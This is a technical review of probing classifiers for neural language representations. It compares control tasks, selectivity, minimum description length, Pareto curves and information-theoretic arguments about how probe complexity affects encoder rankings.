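Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on newspaper text, using the first layer of ELMo. For edges, the simplest probe is bilinear. It scores a pair of words by multiplying each coordinate of one vector by each coordinate of the other and taking a weighted sum. The table gives accuracies in percent with the default settings, and again after Hewitt and Liang chose a restraint for each probe to raise its selectivity. (Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

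| Task and probe | Default, real / control | Selectivity | Restrained, real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
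| Edges, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP's hidden layer made it far better than the linear probe at memorizing random tags, raising the control score by 21.6 points, but it raised the real score by only 0.1 points. Even the linear probe memorized enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right.

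On dependency edge prediction, MLPs with one and two hidden layers beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntactic trees. The results for restrained probes partly support this. The MLP with one hidden layer loses its lead once it is about as selective as the bilinear probe, but the one with two hidden layers still leads by 1.8 points. The bilinear probe also improved by 2.0 points when restrained, so its default score understated what it could extract.

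The paper's text lists the bilinear probe's default selectivity as 16.7, which is the figure with dropout. Selectivity calculated from the default scores is 6.6. The bilinear probe is still the most selective of the three, but by a much smaller margin than the reported figure would indicate.

### Which restraints worked

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best. For part-of-speech tagging, cutting an MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units, which many researchers use, are larger than they need to be.

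The restrained probes also make a cleaner comparison possible. A linear probe whose weight matrix has rank 10 first reduces the vector to 10 numbers, just as an MLP with 10 hidden units does, and both have about 10,700 weights. They differ only in the ReLU. It raised the real score by 0.2 points and the control score by 16.6, so the non-linear function itself helps a probe memorize, even with no more weights. (One passage of the paper gives the MLP 45 hidden units, but the notes to the results say 10.)

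Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on part of speech, but on edges it greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Penalizing large weights worked for both tasks, but only at some strengths, and nothing indicated in advance which to use. Stopping training early had little effect on part of speech but helped the MLPs somewhat on edges. Dropout, the most popular of these methods at the time, lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech MLPs but greatly helped the bilinear probe.

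### Rankings by accuracy and by selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained LSTM that takes ELMo's word vectors as input. Each arrow goes from the linear or bilinear probe to an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Representation | Part of speech, accuracy | Part of speech, selectivity | Edges, accuracy | Edges, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 → 97.3 | 26.0 → 4.5 | 89.7 → 92.5 | 6.7 → −1.0 |
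| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 → 97.0 | 31.4 → 8.8 | 84.5 → 89.5 | 6.2 → 1.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 → 97.1 | 20.6 → 1.6 | 79.9 → 86.5 | −4.3 → −9.0 |

On edges, the order by accuracy is the same under both probes, as expected from the 2018 survey, but the gaps shrink. The first layer's lead over the untrained LSTM falls from 9.8 points to 6.0. On part of speech, the swap between the untrained LSTM and ELMo's second layer (see the opening section) could easily be noise, because the 0.1-point gap under the MLP is about one score's standard error (roughly 0.09 points with about 40,000 test words).

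Switching from accuracy to selectivity changes the comparison between layers more than switching probes does. With both probes, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second on part-of-speech tagging, but the second has clearly higher selectivity, which is the kind of reversal Belinkov warned about.

Nearly all of the reversal comes from the control task. With the linear probe, the second layer scores 0.6 points lower than the first on the real task and 6.0 points lower on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, and that probes use the word's identity to guess its tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is weak evidence of how well it represents parts of speech. But a layer can also have higher selectivity because its vectors carry less information about word identity, even if they carry no more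 about grammar than those of the layer below. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

For edges, even which layer is more selective depends on the probe. The second layer is more selective than the first under the MLP but 0.5 points less selective under the bilinear probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe it as more selective throughout. A difference this small means little, because two default runs of the bilinear probe on the first layer, reported in different parts of the paper, scored 89.0% and 89.7%.

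### Shrinking the training set

A probe with few examples has less to memorize from. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, kept their probe fixed, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and cut its training data to 10% and then 1%. The smallest set has about 400 sentences, or roughly 9,500 words. They compared LSTM encoders of similar design that had learned different tasks from the same news text. These are part-of-speech accuracies for the first layer of encoders trained on 5 million sentences, without attention:

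| Encoder | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading in both directions | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| English–German translation | 95.8 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| SkipThought | 94.3 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 |
| No encoder, each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

The language model leads the untrained encoder by 2.5 points with all the data and by 19.5 points with 1% of it. The smaller gap alone could suggest that training taught the language model little about parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder also falls behind the autoencoder and even a simple list of each word's most frequent tag. The four trained encoders rank in the same order at every data size.

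Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe memorizes combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained encoder than with vectors from any trained one. The neighbouring words can be recovered from the untrained encoder's vectors, and a probe with enough data can use them to predict the tag.

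### Probes that read the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that trained encoders also preserve information about neighbouring words. From BERT's vector for a single word, an MLP with 64 hidden units correctly identified the next word up to 62.3% of the time and the previous word up to 51.2%, out of 8,282 possible words. For words two places away, the best accuracy was 24.2%. From BERT's input vectors, which contain no context, the best accuracy for any neighbour was about 12%.

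A probe that can detect "the" just before "run" can label "run" as a noun, even if the encoder has not encoded that information itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that existing controls cannot rule it out. Hewitt and Liang's control labels do not depend on context, so a probe that relies on neighbouring words would gain accuracy on the real task but not on the control, and would therefore look selective.

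An MLP can combine a word with its neighbour in this way more easily than a linear probe can, so some of its gain on syntactic tasks might come from grammar it has learned itself.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also question whether restricting a probe makes it a fairer test of an encoder. They compared BERT's sixth layer with its input vectors on two dependency tasks. When they limited the probe to very few hidden units, the two scored about the same. When they cut the training data, the input vectors scored higher with up to 1,024 examples on one task and up to 512 on the other. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe first learns simple cues, such as the word "the", and that these are easiest to find in vectors that represent only the word itself.

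In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, by contrast, less training data made the trained language model's advantage clearer. Their smallest training set was more than twice the size of Kunz and Kuhlmann's largest, which had 4,096 examples, and the two studies used different tasks. A cut in training data that reveals memorizing in one study may leave a probe too little data to use context at all in another.

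Vector size can also affect probing scores. ELMo's word vectors have half as many coordinates as its upper layers, and they scored lower than its first layer at every training size. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, the doubled vectors scored higher than the first layer with up to 2,048 training examples. A copy adds no information, so the improvement must come from the way the probe trains.

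### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to choose a restraint by hand, and Zhang and Bowman had to choose a training size. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the probe's effort without such choices. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the encoder's vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, a probe can compress them into few bits.

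The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count as well. The online code does this indirectly, by sending the labels in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label when there are *K* classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
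4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain.

With *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total is:

description length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* + (sum of −log₂ *p* over all later labels)

This example has 16 words, divided into blocks of 4, 4 and 8, and four possible tags. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each applies to every label in its block.

| Block | Labels | Real task, *p* | Bits | Control task, *p* | Bits |
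|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | no probe | 8.0 | no probe | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | 16 | | 13.2 | | 24.0 |

Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits. Dividing 32 by each total gives a compression of 2.4 for the real task and 1.3 for the control. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports this ratio to compare datasets of different sizes. The two probes might be equally accurate after all 16 labels, but the control task still has the longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

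Voita and Titov also use a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training with this code removes units the probe doesn't need.

They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks. The results below are for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Online code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control |
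|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

With word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because both the vectors and the random tags depend only on the word. The description length is still shorter for the real tags (173, compared with 302 for the random tags), because random tags take a lot of data to learn, however accurate the probe eventually becomes.

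Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In all ten, the first layer had the shortest code for the real task, followed by the second layer and then the word vectors. They present this stability as an advantage over accuracy, but the layers have the same order in their published accuracies in all ten settings too. Accuracy was unstable in other ways. For the word vectors, it was higher on the control task than on the real one in eight settings and lower in two. Changing the random starting weights could also reverse the accuracy ranking of the two upper layers. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% in one run, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% in another, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

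These ten settings support the survey's claim for MLPs of different sizes and depths. However, none of the probes is linear, and the ranking covers only three layers of one model.

The same scores show that a second hidden layer made the probe slower to learn part of speech and hardly changed its accuracy. For every hidden-layer size and every ELMo layer, the online code for the real task was 2,000 to 8,000 bits longer with two hidden layers than with one.

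Description length and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. The first layer has the shorter description length (96 against 115), but the second is more selective even with this probe (7.9 against 5.6). The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control, not because description length is measured in bits. Subtracting the real code length from the control's gives 419 for the first layer and 602 for the second, which would put the second ahead again. A researcher therefore has to decide whether a layer should score higher for making words harder to identify.

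Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, which is true for part of speech but not for all of the seven other tasks. The first layer always scores best with the variational code. With the online code, the second layer scores slightly better on two of the seven, named entity recognition and relation classification, and its accuracy is also slightly higher on both.

### Accuracy against complexity

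In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against choosing a single probe. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep each probe only if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form a curve of the best accuracy available at each level of complexity, and the area under it gives a single score for the representation.

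They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, a measure of its overall size. For MLPs with zero to five hidden layers, they shuffle the labels and record how many the probe can memorize. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle labels across individual occurrences, so "run" may get a different label each time it appears, and they measure accuracy on the training data.

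With the simplest probes, the best representation was usually a one-hot vector, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains no context. Word identity is the most useful single cue for a tag, and a very simple probe can use little else. In English part-of-speech tagging, one-hot vectors did best with the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a language model related to BERT, did best with the most complex ones. A researcher who used only the simplest probes would have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT, which Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical. However, they trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe and froze all the other representations, which gave the one-hot vectors an advantage.

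The choice of complexity measure can also change which encoder ranks higher. The table compares the areas on part-of-speech prediction for a multilingual BERT and for fastText, whose word vectors don't depend on context.

| Language | Nuclear norm, BERT / fastText | Rank, BERT / fastText | Shuffled labels, BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
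| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

The same encoder ranks first under all three measures only in English and Turkish. Most of the differences are small, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the task. In English, giving each word its most frequent tag is already 86% accurate, which leaves little room for an encoder's information about context to improve the result. Linear probes also did almost as well as MLPs.

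They therefore recommend harder tasks, such as recovering the full dependency tree of a sentence. On that task, when complexity was measured with shuffled labels, BERT led fastText by 0.57 to 0.40 in English and by 0.51 to 0.38 in Finnish, but trailed slightly in Marathi. MLPs also did clearly better than linear probes. This fits the edge results of Hewitt and Liang and the survey's remark that deeper probes help most with more demanding structure. The choice of probe may therefore matter most on tasks that separate encoders well.

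### Objections to control tasks

A high control score shows that a probe can memorize, but the probe may not do so when the labels follow a pattern that is easier to learn. Voita and Titov found direct evidence of this with their variational code. For both real and random tags on ELMo's first layer, they started with the same MLP, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training had removed the unneeded units, 55 and 35 remained for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones. The MLP used little of its capacity on the real task, so its low selectivity is weak evidence of how it reached its real score.

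*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb. The best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. The paper also asks why a probe should lose credit for memorizing at all, since anyone who knows a language has memorized its words. (Its proposed replacement, control functions, belongs with the theory in the next section.)

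The paper also disagrees with Hewitt and Liang about what the probes' mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang's MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang think it combined two cues, the final "s" and the capital letter, that the encoder had kept separate. The paper replies that the MLP still made slightly fewer mistakes overall, so the linear probe misrepresents the encoder more often.

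Control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, however, it rose from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 75.7% on the untrained LSTM, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on the same vectors than for comparing two encoders.

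Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If each sentence in a tree depth or coordination inversion task got a random label, every probe would score at chance, because test sentences rarely repeat training sentences and memorized labels would be useless. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with two equally likely answers. Such a control can catch shortcuts that carry over to new sequences. But when control accuracy stays at chance, selectivity is little more than accuracy minus a constant, so it cannot show which probe memorizes more.

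### Control tasks on recent models

Researchers still use control tasks on much larger models, and the results show that the meaning of selectivity depends heavily on the task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* applied control tasks to 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural. It was close to zero for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", even in early layers where accuracy was 0.8 or higher. Linear probes were more selective than MLPs on both tasks, although MLPs were more accurate on base forms.

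The paper attributes the high accuracy on base forms mostly to surface correlations, but the design of the control may explain the low selectivity just as well. The written word nearly always determines its base form, so the real task, like the control, is largely a matter of looking words up. A probe could do both tasks this way, and the difference in accuracy would be near zero whatever the encoder had learned.

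*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which follows language models through their training, reports negative selectivity at every stage for a word's depth in the dependency tree and for the length of its dependency link. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so labels fixed for each word were easier to learn than the real ones. On tasks about short word sequences, none of the test sequences had occurred in training, and the control probe did worse than always guessing the average. This made selectivity higher than the real score.

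Control tasks detect whether a probe scores well by memorizing words' labels, which is impossible if no test word occurs in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, omits a control task for this reason. Acs and colleagues also split their morphology data by word, so their MLPs could not have gained by memorizing the labels of test words.

A control can also serve as a pass mark. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses MLP probes on six language models and counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the probe's top ten. For the colour of an object, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.99, but they did equally well on control labels, so the task failed the test in every model. There may be so few common colours that ten guesses are nearly always enough. For the first letter of a word, the probe on one Gemma model scored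 0.912 and beat its control by 0.57. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate vectors, had scored only 0.081. The probe's lead over its control gives some reason to believe that the MLP found information the logit lens had missed.

The most careful adaptation of Hewitt and Liang's control replaces word identity with the most likely shortcut in the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The first control gives every vector at the same position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang do with words. The second shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes beat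 the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

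## Theory: what a more powerful probe can and cannot show

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks because they thought a probe could be too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues instead that researchers should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. Most of the argument is simple mathematics, but it ultimately implies that there is nothing for a comparison between encoders to measure.

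### The argument for the most powerful probe

The argument begins with a premise about purpose: probing should measure the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*T*) = −(sum over values *t* of *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*))

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

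*H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Suppose a property has two equally common values, so *H*(*T*) is 1 bit, and each vector makes one of them 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers have to use a probe's. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the correct value. It splits into two parts:

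cross-entropy = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the property using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, so subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If the probe in the example gives the more likely value a probability of 70% instead of 90%, its cross-entropy is 0.64 bits, and the estimate of the mutual information is 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a higher lower bound, which is closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

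Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) adopt this standard in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They look for which coordinates of a vector carry a property, and consider the best probe to be the one that gives the highest estimate of mutual information. They still use a linear classifier in most of their experiments, and report that non-linear probes had only modest advantages.

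The bound applies to cross-entropy on unseen examples, while most of the comparisons in earlier sections use accuracy. A deeper probe can have higher accuracy and still have worse cross-entropy if it assigns very high probability to its wrong answers. Apart from this mismatch, the mathematics is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the premise that probing should measure mutual information.

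### What an ideal probe would do to comparisons

The main reason to reject it comes from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function *f* of a sentence *S*:

*I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors cannot contain information about grammar that the sentence lacks. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the same point about deterministic language models and concludes that researchers should study how a model organizes the information it was given.

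*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* then assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. There are infinitely many possible sentences, but they can be listed one by one, whereas the possible vectors form a continuum, so an exact coincidence has essentially zero probability. This argument ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models of the type behind most chatbots also map different prompts to different vectors. If the assumption about BERT holds, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from its vectors to the sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does.

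This reasoning also applies to untrained encoders. An encoder with random weights will normally give different sentences different vectors, so it contains the same information. An ideal probe would therefore score equally well on every encoder that keeps its inputs distinct, trained or not. The paper accepts this consequence and calls the search for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under its own definition, because the answer is known in advance.

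Encoders that discard information, such as fastText, which ignores context, are an exception. An ideal probe would score BERT at least as high as fastText on every property of words, but we can know this without training a probe.

The paper's experiments show that real probes are far from ideal. For each language and representation, 50 MLPs were trained with randomly chosen settings, and the one that performed best on validation data was kept. The table gives part-of-speech results in bits for four of the eleven languages tested.

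| Language | *H*(*T*) | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Estimated advantage of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The estimate is negative in six of the eleven languages, but the true value cannot be negative. A BERT vector identifies its word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's. In Turkish, the fastText probe recovered 2.80 bits and the BERT probe only 2.67, so BERT's vectors must contain at least about 2.80 bits, more than their probe recovered.

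The argument for using the best probe applies to one representation at a time. Because probing scores are only lower bounds on the information in a representation, the encoder with the higher score does not necessarily contain more information, even when every encoder gets the best probe anyone could train.

The paper acknowledges that researchers may care about how easily a probe can extract information, but calls for a more precise definition of ease. It argues that the number of layers is a poor measure, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

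### Control functions and control tasks

The paper's replacement for control tasks is the control function. A control task keeps the representation and randomizes the labels. A control function *c* keeps the labels and removes something from the representation, for example by replacing a BERT vector with the fastText vector of the same word. The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

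gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

The last column of the table above estimates this quantity. Because *c*(*R*) is computed from *R*, the true gain equals the information *R* adds for someone who already has *c*(*R*). Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing estimates a version of this added information for a limited family of probes. With such probes, the gain and the added information can differ, because a linear probe may be unable to recover the fastText vector from the BERT one. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that a sentence adds to a word. This is a property of language, so it would be the same for every encoder that loses no information.

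Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original worry. They write the cross-entropy as:

cross-entropy = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL

Cross-entropy can be low because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe has learned the task well enough to make KL small. They conclude that it is legitimate to ask which of the two explains a score. Under the formula, however, a probe cannot make up for missing information, because KL cannot fall below zero.

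The same formula gives the theoretical meaning of a probe gain. When a researcher replaces a linear probe with an MLP on the same vectors, *H*(*T*) and *I*(*T*; *R*) stay the same, so any fall in cross-entropy is entirely a fall in KL. It measures how much worse the linear probe was at approximating the true probabilities. For encoders A and B under the same kind of probe:

cross-entropy of B − cross-entropy of A = (information in A − information in B) + (KL for B − KL for A)

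If neither encoder loses information, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from the probe's errors. Ranking such encoders by their probing scores therefore shows how well their vectors suit the probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If both use cross-entropy, each criterion is, up to a constant, the sum of an information term and a difference in probe error. The information term is the mutual information for control tasks and the gain for control functions. The difference is the KL divergence on the control minus the KL divergence on the real task, so the control partly cancels the probe's own error. Belinkov accepted that the result holds "both theoretically and empirically".

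The support is weaker than that because the control errors in the two formulas are different quantities, even though the formulas have the same form. One is the probe's error on random labels, and the other is its error on real labels when it has only the reduced vector. Zhu and Rudzicz make the difference negligible by assuming perfectly random controls, from which a probe can learn only how common each label is. But Hewitt and Liang's probes learned up to 93% of their control labels.

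Zhu and Rudzicz tested more than 10,000 probe settings on a multilingual BERT in three languages. Spearman's correlation between selectivity and the control-function criterion is 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They say the criteria agree highly because these values are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, which range from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, and none of them compares the two criteria with both measured in cross-entropy, which is the comparison the theory is about. A researcher who used both criteria to choose a probe could easily get two different probes.

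### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the computing power of whoever is using it. For example, by Shannon's definition, an intercepted message in code contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code. But the message is useless to an enemy who cannot break it.

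Let *V* be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Then:

*H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) = the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in *V* can reach from *R*

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *T*) = *H*ᵥ(*T*) − *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*)

*H*ᵥ(*T*) is the lowest cross-entropy without the vector. The family *V* must include probes that ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore the vector by setting its weights to zero. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

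Processing can increase usable information. Decoding a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans it describes, but an ordinary reader who could use almost none of that information before may be able to use a great deal of it afterward. Similarly, the later layers in Alain and Bengio's experiments held more information that linear probes could use than earlier layers did, although they could not contain more in total.

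Layers can also discard information. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use this to explain why probes often score highest on middle layers. In their account, classes become easier to separate in higher layers but the mutual information falls, and the best score is where these effects balance. The researchers tested this explanation by probing speech models for words and phonemes.

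A linear probe's score may be far too low as an estimate of mutual information but accurate as an estimate of usable information, which in this case means the information that linear probes can use. Similarly, Lee and colleagues say that an expressive probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests only whether it is linearly decodable.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for chemistry, shows how the two questions can be confused. It removed from each vector everything that a linear regression could predict from a material's composition, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear regression explained none of the variance, but an ensemble of decision trees explained between 68% and 95%. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. But the removal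 was only linear, and the trees' score correctly shows that non-linear information about composition remained. The score is misleading only if one assumes that the removal was complete.

For ordinary classifiers, an MLP probe can use at least as much information as a linear probe, provided the MLP family includes every linear probe. With ReLU, two hidden units per class are enough to represent any linear probe, one for the positive part of the class score and one for the negative part. Kavuri and colleagues' MLP had 128 hidden units for 23 misconceptions, so the best MLP of that kind could not have had a higher cross-entropy than the best linear probe. The best explanation for their trained MLP's lower score is therefore too little data or the training method.

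Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on such estimation errors. With *N* examples and probabilities that are never too extreme, the error is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows with the complexity of the probe family, and the second is proportional to 1/√*N*. For typical families, the first term also shrinks as 1/√*N*. A researcher who switches to an MLP is therefore estimating a larger quantity and needs more data to estimate it accurately.

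The definition leaves open which family to use. It also does not distinguish what the encoder has computed from what the probe computes. If an MLP computes a property from simpler facts in the vector, the property counts as information usable by MLPs, just as it would if the encoder had already computed it.

### Two encoders that change places

Because usable information depends on the probe family, changing the family can reverse the ranking of two encoders. Suppose a probe must predict whether two random bits differ, where each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Encoder A stores both bits. Encoder B stores the first bit and an answer to whether the bits differ, but that answer is randomly wrong 10% of the time.

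| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear boundary | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the best MLP | 100% | 90% |
| Information usable by linear probes | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information usable by MLPs | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Encoder A poses the same problem as the subject–verb agreement example in the opening section, which an MLP can solve but a linear probe cannot. On encoder B, both probes can reach 90% accuracy by copying the stored answer. No probe can do better, because the first bit alone does not indicate whether that answer is wrong. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP therefore turns A's 15-point deficit into a 10-point lead.

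A fitted logistic regression would do worse than 75% on A. It minimizes cross-entropy, and because neither bit alone is correlated with the answer, cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero and each answer gets a probability of one half. A therefore has no information usable by linear probes. Lee and Kondor tested this case with the two bits embedded in 64-dimensional vectors. Their linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a probe that could also use products of coordinates was right every time.

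More data would not remove the reversal, because it occurs between the best possible probes of each kind. So no theorem can guarantee that a deeper probe will preserve the ranking of every pair of encoders. The claim in the 2018 survey can only be an observation about the encoders and tasks that researchers have compared. If encoder B also stored the second bit, an MLP would score 100% on both encoders, so B would lead under the linear probe but tie under the MLP.

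In one special case, the best probe on A is guaranteed to be at least as good as the best probe on B, whether both probes are linear or both are MLPs. This happens when each of B's vectors is a fixed linear function of A's vector for the same input. Combining that function with the weights of a linear probe on B, or with the first layer of an MLP on B, gives a probe of the same kind on A that makes identical predictions. For example, one of Eger and colleagues' sentence encoders averages the word vectors, and another joins their average, minimum and maximum into a longer vector. Given enough data, the average cannot beat the longer vector under either kind of probe. Encoders trained separately rarely have this relationship.

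Lee and Kondor report a real-language case that resembles the two-bit example. They trained probes to detect when a subject and verb disagree in number, using three sizes of the Pythia language model. The bilinear probe multiplies matching coordinates of the subject's and the verb's vectors. The quadratic probe first reduces each vector to about 29 directions that simpler probes had found useful.

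| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Quadratic on reduced vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.738 | 0.780 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.735 | 0.786 | 0.869 |

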